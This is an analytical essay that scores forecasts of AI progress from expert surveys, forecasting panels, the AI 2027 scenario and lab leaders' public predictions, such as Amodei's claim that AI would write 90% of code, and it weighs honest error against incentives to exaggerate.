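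People's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the danger to humanity by 2100. Their accuracy so far is therefore no reason to trust either the more worried or the less worried people more about that danger, at least until the next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

AI researchers have a more erratic record over similar periods. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran the 2016 survey that Levermore scored. It went to people who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 replied. Their Brier score of 0.19 was respectable, and they predicted the general pace of progress about right. Levermore judged that AI had moved faster than they expected at writing text and code, and slower at games and robotics. The writer Scott Alexander graded the same answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that the researchers had expected six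 milestones too early and six too late.

Grace repeated the questions in summer 2022 with about 740 researchers, and their forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones arrived, all earlier than the median forecast. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. Some had happened before the survey. An AI system beat top poker players in 2019, for example, but the 2022 respondents expected that in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones that they had put four to ten years away.

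Alexander suspects that many researchers name whatever number of years sounds reasonable, such as a few years for something that seems hard but possible. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the typical expected date became three years later, about half the shift that would occur if people always gave the same number of years. On that view, the 2016 panel did well partly because AI happened to master the medium-hard tasks on schedule. This can't fully explain the 2016 result, because Levermore's shuffled forecasts did much worse than the real ones. In 2022, though, the order in which researchers expected AI to master the tasks correlated with the actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2.

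### Benchmark scores a year ahead

The most accurate forecasts on record come from a survey that the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, ran for 2025. The AI Digest recruited 421 people through its newsletter and X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes most respondents as early in their careers and expecting very fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

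| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |
| Cybench (hacking-competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
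| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

RE-Bench has its own scale, on which 1 is the level of human experts. For the other four benchmarks, the last column measures gains in log-odds, so points near the top of the scale count for more. By this measure, SWE-bench scores improved only about half as much as respondents expected, which makes the forecast look worse than a seven-point miss. Some respondents answered before the organisers added the scores of OpenAI's o3 model to the survey, and from the older starting score of 55%, the ratio of actual to expected improvement would be 0.7.

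The median was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Epoch AI attributes the large miss on Cybench to the reasoning in respondents' written explanations. Some called the tasks hard without extending the existing trend, and others thought labs would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny it would bring. The RE-Bench result is less reliable than it looks because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems.

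One-year benchmark forecasts are easier because the forecaster can see the current score and often earlier ones, a year leaves little time for a new training method to change the trend, and labs work directly on raising the best-known scores. The 2022 tournament covered three years in which labs introduced chatbots and then reasoning models. AI may also be harder to forecast than most subjects. Alexander cites an analysis in which predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a simple formula by less on 56 AI questions than on the site's questions in general, though those particular AI questions may just have been more difficult.

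Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) did not forecast accurately even over a short horizon. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the panel for new forecasts every month and tied part of the pay to accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

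In a survey open from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The miss is less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader pointed out in a comment that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

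LEAP's time-horizon forecasts were also soon out of date. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, METR's older rate. They also expected the 80% horizon not to reach eight hours until 2030. Doubling every seven months would get it there in the autumn of 2027, so they must have expected a slowdown or doubted that METR could measure horizons that long.

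FrontierMath allows a rough comparison between the two surveys, though they may have counted scores somewhat differently. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest's respondents predicted a score of 40% by the end of that year. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel he had joined, predicted 32% by the end of 2026. His number was lower even though he had about seven more months of evidence and a deadline one year later. LEAP's median expert expected 75% by 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score at 94% by September 2026.

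The AI Digest group may have done well because its members expected very fast progress, as well as because of the questions they were asked. People with that expectation will look accurate in a fast year whether or not they are skilled forecasters, and one year of results can't show whether they are. There is a little evidence against this explanation, since members who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 had made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest of the group but were no more accurate.

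### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

Respondents to the AI Digest survey did less well on its questions about consequences outside benchmarks. Four of these questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of a danger from its models during 2025.

| OpenAI's rating | Median probability of the rise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Rose |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, medium to high | 30% | Rose |
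| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Acting autonomously, low to medium | 65% | Rose |

On the three questions that resolved, these probabilities have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but the forecasts were clearly off on weapons. A model could earn OpenAI's "high" rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving real help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued correctly that the first was out of reach but overlooked how close the second was. Superforecasters and biologists in a separate study also badly underestimated how much models could help.

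OpenAI also decides its own risk ratings, unlike its benchmark results, so respondents had to predict the company's judgement and candour as well as its models' capabilities. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, forecasts on the persuasion question could no longer be scored.

Respondents made their largest error on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the true starting figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents had reasoned that revenue would double or triple, but tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. Most of the error therefore came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold.

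Superforecasters made a similar mistake for 2026. According to Todd, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

But AI Digest respondents overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The actual figure was about 0.6%. A regulator who relied on the survey would have been well prepared for the benchmark scores, but would have underestimated the size of the industry and overestimated how many voters would be asking for action.

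### Mathematical discoveries

Forecasters were furthest off on new mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000, and people had solved only one of them by 2025. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers answered a survey on when AI would solve an open problem of that kind. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, in September 2026. If the solution stands, the pace multiplier is about 17.

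A median date shows only when the researchers thought a solution had become as likely as not. Scoring their forecast carefully would also require the probability they gave 2026, which could have been 10% or 0.1%.

LEAP's question has the opposite weakness, because its 2040 deadline is too distant to test whether forecasters expected a solution soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises forecasts from 277 experts, who were asked in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem. The median probability for 2040 was 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%. Scored as a yes, a 60% forecast earns a decent Brier score of 0.16, even if the panellist who made it thought a solution in 2026 practically impossible. Forecasts with earlier deadlines are a better test. Todd had given a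 7% chance to a solution by December 2027, which earns a much worse score of 0.86.

Forecasters on Metaculus expected it sooner than the researchers had, though still too late. On *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which had only 17 forecasters, the median date was December 2035 and the chance of a solution before 2030 was 26.5%. That question has stricter criteria, since the AI has to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the result.

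A few people predicted fast progress of this kind. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with foreseeing the advance in mathematics in July 2025, when the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a disagreement over when AI would match the best human forecasters. The election forecaster Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that Cowen was right, at least for the questions on that benchmark. But with so many public figures making predictions about AI, some will be right by luck. An auditor should check Schmidt's and Cowen's other predictions before treating either man's foresight as a standard that institutions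 ought to have met.

### Answers that depend on the wording

Some of the most quoted figures in these surveys are hard to score because it isn't clear what they measure. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

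The survey asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. A reader of the institute's launch post objected that this was a forecast of a vote. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert who is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens could answer 25% without believing that rapid progress has a 25% chance.

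The institute accepted the point, and *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The institute asked in this way because "rapid progress" has no obvious test, while a vote gives a definite answer that can determine people's pay. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. A panellist who expected stagnation still had to choose the slow scenario as the closest match. Neither problem affects LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores or revenue.

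Wording had an even larger effect in the 2016 survey. Researchers asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median answer of 2061, but the median was 2138 when the question was about every occupation. The format also mattered. Levermore notes that people asked when human-level AI would be 50% likely said 40 years, while those asked for its probability in 40 years said 30%. A lab that wanted to show it had expected slow progress could cite one version, and a critic could cite the other. Auditors can limit this selective citation by using only forecasts of specific tasks and reporting the exact question.

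### Grading a story about the future

Most forecasts cover one event at a time. AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes two and a half years of connected events, from the first clumsy AI assistants to AI systems that take over AI research. The main estimate in the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

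That figure depends on how the 15 numerical predictions are combined. Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and they didn't want one subject to dominate. That reason is sensible, but the choice changes the result by roughly ten points or more, so an auditor would want the weights fixed before the outcomes were known.

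The average also hides wide differences between individual predictions. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion months later than predicted. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in AI 2027's published graph, but that graph contained an error, and growth was 104% of the pace in a corrected version. AI 2027 also gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, while its authors now estimate that the real lead is two months at most.

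They also found most of the story's descriptive passages on schedule. This is weaker evidence, because they graded their own predictions and a phrase such as "struggle to get widespread usage" is vague enough to grade generously. They concede that some passages were already true when published.

Todd cites a later estimate from the same group that events had moved at 70 to 90% of the story's pace. By then revenue was far ahead of AI 2027, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd also points out that the story followed the single course its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. A pace below 100% therefore doesn't show that they expected faster progress than occurred.

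Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, made a smaller set of predictions in January 2026. In each of five fields, she chose one task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance. She scored the predictions in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Task with a 20% chance |
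|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game: not done |
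| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper for a top journal: arguably done |

Her probabilities implied five successes by the end of December. By mid-August there were two clear successes and two arguable ones, about what a calibrated forecaster should expect by then. She nevertheless judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, mainly because of mathematics. She noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. On the last task, AI had found proofs that she thought were good enough, but several people told her that it still couldn't write them up well enough to publish.

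### Which groups came closest?

In October 2026 Todd compared how the main groups of forecasters had done over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Superforecasters also underestimated progress more than experts did in the 2022 tournament, but this pattern may not last. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks two years sooner than experts did, and their median date for artificial general intelligence was slightly earlier, 2047 against 2050.

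The groups did not all answer the same questions, and company leaders seldom gave probabilities, so the ranking is partly Todd's judgement. The timing of his comparison also biases it towards the conclusion that people were too cautious, because in October a forecast for the end of December can already have proved too low but not yet too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading labs by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but he couldn't count it as a miss yet. The same bias affects Cotra's August scores and LEAP's results for 2026. It can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, or the misses in the 2022 tournament, where the deadlines had passed.

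The people who answered may not be typical of their professions. Of 4,013 candidates on LEAP's lists of experts, 280 had completed a survey when Murphy and colleagues described the panel. They reached the same main conclusions after adjusting the results to match the candidates' known characteristics, but they could not adjust for unrecorded traits, such as a special interest in AI's future. Only 17% of the researchers invited to the 2022 survey replied. A panel's median can also hide disagreement among its members. About half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

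None of these surveys measures what an institution expected. Twenty of LEAP's 76 industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, but they answer for themselves, and their employers may plan on quite different assumptions. If other evidence shows that a lab misjudged AI progress, the surveys can show whether informed people commonly made the same mistake.

The many misses also reflect a smaller number of mistakes. Todd traces most of his own to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. So he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster rate. Anyone who did the same would have forecast too little progress in mathematics, coding and time horizons all at once.

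His second mistake was to think in percentage points instead of log-odds, which made him underestimate how fast low scores would rise. He had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

The third concerned mathematics. He expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas, so he gave a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem only a 7% chance. Expecting that gap was reasonable in 2025, when there was little evidence about how one led to the other.

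## How accurate have the labs' public predictions been?

In Todd's comparison of forecasters, company leaders were the main group that overestimated progress, though only slightly. Leaders see unreleased models and help decide what their companies build next, so they should be able to forecast better than outsiders. It is hard to check whether they do, because they usually make predictions in interviews and essays, with few definitions and no probabilities.

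Nine of the ten predictions in the table have deadlines that have passed or are close. The other, by Yann LeCun of Meta, has no deadline. Anthropic's statement to the White House and OpenAI's research target came from companies, and the rest are the views of individuals. People remember bold claims better than dull ones, so the share of correct predictions in the table doesn't measure leaders' usual accuracy.

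| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | 2021 | Missed for the job as a whole | He predicted skill, but critics count jobs |
| Yann LeCun, Meta, January 2022 | Models trained only on text will never learn some simple physical facts | None | Missed within about a year | Whether a right answer shows understanding |
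| Elon Musk, xAI, March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | Missed | "Smarter" has no agreed test |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly met | "May" makes the claim hard to fail |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI will arrive in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open | Its chief executive gave a later range the same month |
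| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed on most readings | Whose code, and what "written" means |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code in 12 months | March 2026 | Close at Anthropic, at least | Anthropic's figures are hard to reconcile |
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | Systems that find new insights will likely arrive in 2026 | End of 2026 | Met in mathematics | How original an insight must be |
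| OpenAI, October 2025 | An intern-level AI research assistant is plausible by September 2026 | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI | OpenAI chose the definition and graded itself |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | AI may handle most software engineering in six to 12 months | January 2027 | Open | What counts as an engineer's work |

Musk's claim is wrong by any demanding standard. At the end of 2025, the best models failed about half of the software tasks that took a person five hours.

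Amateur scoreboards are useful for finding public predictions, but their verdicts need checking. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled forecasts, Yudkowsky's bet on an Olympiad gold medal. It counts the predictions by Hinton, Musk, Altman (on agents) and Amodei (on 90% of code) as failures. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate depends on that choice. It marks Hinton wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton forecast that software would do the work better than radiologists, which a count of jobs doesn't test. The growth is good evidence against his separate advice that people should stop training as radiologists.

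### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his best-known prediction on 10 March 2025. He expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said it "may" be writing essentially all of it in 12 months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it.

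Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all the code produced anywhere. Entrepreneur did too, and it dropped his "may", reporting that AI would write every line within a year. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, read the claim more charitably, as a prediction about Anthropic alone. Redwood checked the prediction a little over seven months after he made it, using Amodei's public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees.

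| Whose code | What counts as written by AI | Redwood's estimate, about October 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All professional programmers | Lines merged into shared code | No figure, but well short of the claim | Missed |
| All of Anthropic | Lines merged into shared code | About 50% | Missed |
| All of Anthropic | Any useful code, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Unclear |
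| A minority of Anthropic's teams | Lines merged into shared code | About 90% | Met |

Merged code is code that programmers have added to a shared codebase, where colleagues can use it or the company can release it. Redwood thinks this is what most people mean by the code an engineer has written. A broader count also includes throwaway scripts, which AI produces in large quantities, but this total is hard to measure. The prediction is much easier to meet if it only has to hold for some teams, because a large company is likely to have a few teams far ahead of the rest.

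Amodei defended the prediction twice. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range mostly below what he had predicted. Later, in an interview with Salesforce head Marc Benioff, he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Journalists mostly repeated the "absolutely true" answer.

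The verdict also depends on when the prediction is checked. The Information revisited it after six months, the latest deadline Amodei gave. Redwood reads "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months, with roughly a 65% chance of success by month six. On that reading, the miss has a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Redwood's writer had expected a miss but had not given a full set of probabilities, so an auditor can't score the two forecasts against each other.

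At the end of January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. If that was true of merged code, Anthropic passed 90% no later than 10.6 months after the prediction. Dividing Redwood's median of 4.5 months by 10.6 gives a pace multiplier of at least 0.42.

However, *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) summarises an Anthropic report from October 2026 that put Claude's share of merged code at "over 80%". That could mean 82% or 95%. If it was 82%, the strict version of the prediction still hadn't come true after 19 months, and the multiplier is below 0.25. Cherny may have been counting more loosely, or the report may have given a cautious minimum. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the monthly share of merged lines and the rule for counting them.

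The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up work, even if the share is known exactly. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines of code a day and an AI agent adds 900 lines for charts that nobody would otherwise have bothered to make. AI writes 90% of the code, but the engineer does the original work no faster. Redwood guessed in 2025 that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. A reader objected that merged code should seldom be worthless, because engineers have to check it.

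More recent evidence suggests that the extra code has some value. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Across the company, code per person, sales per representative and the number of contracts processed all rose. The verdict on the 90% claim stands, but the claim now looks less wrong about the direction of change.

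### Agents at work and the research intern

In January 2025, Altman predicted that AI agents might join the workforce and might change what companies produced. Anthropic's experience gives some support for both predictions, since AI was writing about half of its merged code by October. The evidence from Altman's own company is weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher there, ranked by agent use, was using agents only modestly at the start of 2026. The agents' total running time in its research organisation was less than the human working time before June 2026, but 3.1 times as much by mid-August.

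OpenAI's research-intern target had a clearer deadline. In October 2025, Bellan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* that the company was on track internally to have an intern-level assistant by September 2026. Altman said only that "we think it is plausible", as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), and that phrase could describe a 30% chance or an 80% chance.

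On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the target. It defined a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself.

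The definition matters because earlier accounts of the goal were more ambitious. About six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* described a system that would run experiments "autonomously" and make small scientific discoveries. It is doubtful that OpenAI achieved that version, because in the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The September definition allows for this, since an intern works under direction. But those tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition, and OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded.

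The figure of 3.1 doesn't settle the question either. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, it measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails still adds a full workday to the total.

The target was a plan as well as a forecast. Altman called the intern and the later, fully automated researcher the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme. A company can make such a prediction come true by moving staff and computing power to the project, or by defining success more loosely. Meeting the target is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can carry out a plan, but weaker evidence that it can foresee capabilities it isn't working towards.

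### Predictions that were too cautious

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known prediction that was too cautious. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he argued that text leaves out basic facts about the physical world because people find them too obvious to write down. His example was that if someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He thought a model trained only on text would never learn this, not even a "GPT-5000".

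OpenAI's chatbots could answer such questions within about a year. They might have memorised LeCun's example, which people had discussed online, so a fair test has to use new objects and situations. Later models also handle these. A defender of LeCun could argue that answering correctly is different from understanding, but testing the prediction would then require a measure of understanding that a model could pass or fail.

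In 2023 LeCun argued that small errors on each token compound, so long answers are almost bound to go wrong. He said only a major redesign could fix this. But reasoning models can often correct their errors, and models' time horizons have since grown from minutes to about a working week. Whether LeCun was wrong depends on whether the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models counts as a major redesign. These models still write one token at a time, which suggests that it doesn't.

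Lab leaders have also disagreed widely about the general pace of progress. AI Forecast Ledger lists LeCun as expecting human-level AI in about a decade, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as expecting artificial general intelligence in five to ten years. Musk's date was the end of 2025. Because these forecasts are so far apart, at least one leader is likely to look far-sighted afterwards, whether or not labs in general are good at forecasting.

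Some lab leaders' correct predictions are missing from the record because nobody can date them. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019 he and his colleagues predicted that models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. That would be an impressive forecast, but an auditor would need a document from 2019 to credit it.

### Do six months mean six to 18?

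Todd suggests correcting for leaders' optimism by assuming that something they expect in six months will take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as they say. Only four of the predictions have an arrival date clear enough to test this even roughly.

| Prediction | Stated wait | Actual wait | Actual wait ÷ stated wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of Anthropic's merged code | 6 months | At most 10.6 months, or more than 19 | At most 1.8, or more than 3 |
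| Agents change companies' output, judged by running time at OpenAI | 12 months | About 17 months | 1.4 |
| Systems find new insights, judged by the September 2026 result on a Millennium Prize Problem | 19 months | About 15 months | 0.8 |
| Intern-level research assistant | 11 months | About 10 months | 0.9 |

The rule does fairly well. Two capabilities arrived slightly before the stated deadline, one arrived within the range, and the result for code depends on which of Anthropic's figures is right. For code, the rule would also have been more accurate than the leaders' stated deadlines. If the 90% share arrived in month 10.6, a forecast that named month 6 would have a CRPS of 4.6 months, where lower is better, while one that spread its probability evenly over months 6 to 18 would score 1.2.

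But Todd proposed the rule after seeing the results, and outcomes easily fall within a range whose end is three times its beginning. The test also leaves out predictions that haven't come true or that have no agreed way to check them, such as Musk's. This makes leaders look more accurate, because the longest delays can't be measured yet.

The rule is least useful for the most important predictions. If a company expects something in two years, the rule gives a range of two to six years. For Anthropic's March 2025 statement about powerful AI, that range is from about the end of 2026 to 2031.

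In March 2025, Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different dates for similar capabilities. The company told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, with "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confidence, that in two to four years models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote work. His range, March 2027 to March 2029, begins about when the company's ends, so powerful AI arriving in 2028 would fit his forecast but not the company's.

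### Better information or a reason to exaggerate?

Lab leaders may expect fast progress because they see results from models that the public won't use for months and know how much computing power their companies have ordered. That knowledge would help explain why leaders were only slightly too optimistic while most outsiders were too cautious.

The labs also have reasons to make bold forecasts. A company that seems close to powerful AI can more easily attract investors, customers and staff. Such forecasts can also help labs influence policy. In the talk where he made the 90% prediction, Amodei argued that American limits on chip exports were essential, and listeners who expected powerful AI within a few years had more reason to agree. Redwood notes that Anthropic has an incentive both to exaggerate progress and to insist that its past predictions were right.

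Labs also have reasons not to exaggerate. A lab that wants to avoid strict rules has a reason to play down how capable its models will become. Redwood also points out that Anthropic's plans for reducing the risks of AI depend partly on people trusting what it says about capabilities. Even an announcement of fast progress can serve different purposes, because it could both encourage investors and alarm legislators. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI described its faster research on the same weekend that its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

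Public statements can't separate exaggeration from honest error, because they leave out what the leader privately believed:

stated date − actual date = (stated date − believed date) + (believed date − actual date)

A lab leader's public prediction can miss because of exaggeration, honest error, or both. Suppose two leaders both predict a capability in six months, and it arrives in ten. One privately expected nine months and took three off for effect, while the other expected six. Their public records are identical, even though the first leader was less honest and had a much more accurate private forecast.

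A longer record would help only partly. If leaders consistently predicted correctly which capabilities would come first, that would be evidence that they were well informed, just as Levermore's shuffled forecasts showed that researchers had some idea of the order. But leaders who knew the order could still make every date earlier to impress investors. Their predictions would then look the same as those of well-informed people who were sincerely too optimistic about the pace.

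Statements about the present are easier to judge than forecasts. When Amodei called the 90% prediction "absolutely true", he was making a claim his company could have checked. Redwood disagreed with him. It also suspects that his earlier figure of "70, 80, 90%" was a misleading way of expressing a vague idea of the share, and concludes that people should put little trust in his off-the-cuff remarks. It trusts precise claims in Anthropic's system cards more, because the company has more ways to catch errors in them. To estimate exaggeration in forecasts, an auditor would need what leaders wrote privately at the time, such as internal probabilities or the dates on which they based their budgets.

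### What Anthropic's staff expect by 2030

A staff survey is one way to learn what people inside a lab expect without relying on its leaders' speeches. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of 1,334 Anthropic employees with those of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The table combines its main findings with figures from 박정환's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the study.

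| Expectation for 2030 | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their own work time that AI could cover | 75% | 28% of workers' time |
| Growth in American GDP that the median person's answers imply | 17.1% | 5.4% |

According to the study, the employees' answers are not Anthropic's plans or official forecasts. The employees are also an unusual group, since people who expect fast progress are more likely to take a job at an AI company. Their daily experience with AI differs too. Among staff, 59% said that AI cuts the time needed for a suitable task by at least three quarters, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. The survey can't show how much of the gap in expectations comes from that experience and how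 much from who joins the company.

The two groups also answered under slightly different conditions. The adults came from an opt-in online panel, and between 12% and 21% of them picked "don't know", depending on the question. The researchers left those answers out. Employees could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

Nobody can score these forecasts yet. The 91% is the share of employees who expect a Nobel-level discovery to be possible by 2030, not a 91% probability that it will be. If AI reaches that level in time, 91% of the employees and 39% of the adults who gave an answer will have been right, and the rest wrong. The result will also be little help in judging Anthropic's statement to the White House, which gave a date about three years earlier and described much broader abilities than a single discovery.

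The question also needs a rule for settling it. Nobel committees often wait decades to reward a discovery, and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, where AI has made its clearest advances. Anthropic could appoint a panel of scientists now to decide at the end of 2030 whether an AI system has made a discovery of Nobel standard.

The forecasts about people's own work will be harder to score because the work is changing. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's employees already spend time building tools to monitor their agents. By 2030, few of them may still do the tasks they had in mind when they answered in August 2026. To score their answers, Anthropic would need to keep a list of those tasks and test AI systems on them later.

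Official statistics will eventually show how fast GDP grew, but neither group forecast growth directly. The researchers calculated the growth rates by putting each person's other answers into an economic model. Even the public's 5.4% is about twice the usual American rate, so a large error in 2030 could come from the model as well as from people's expectations.

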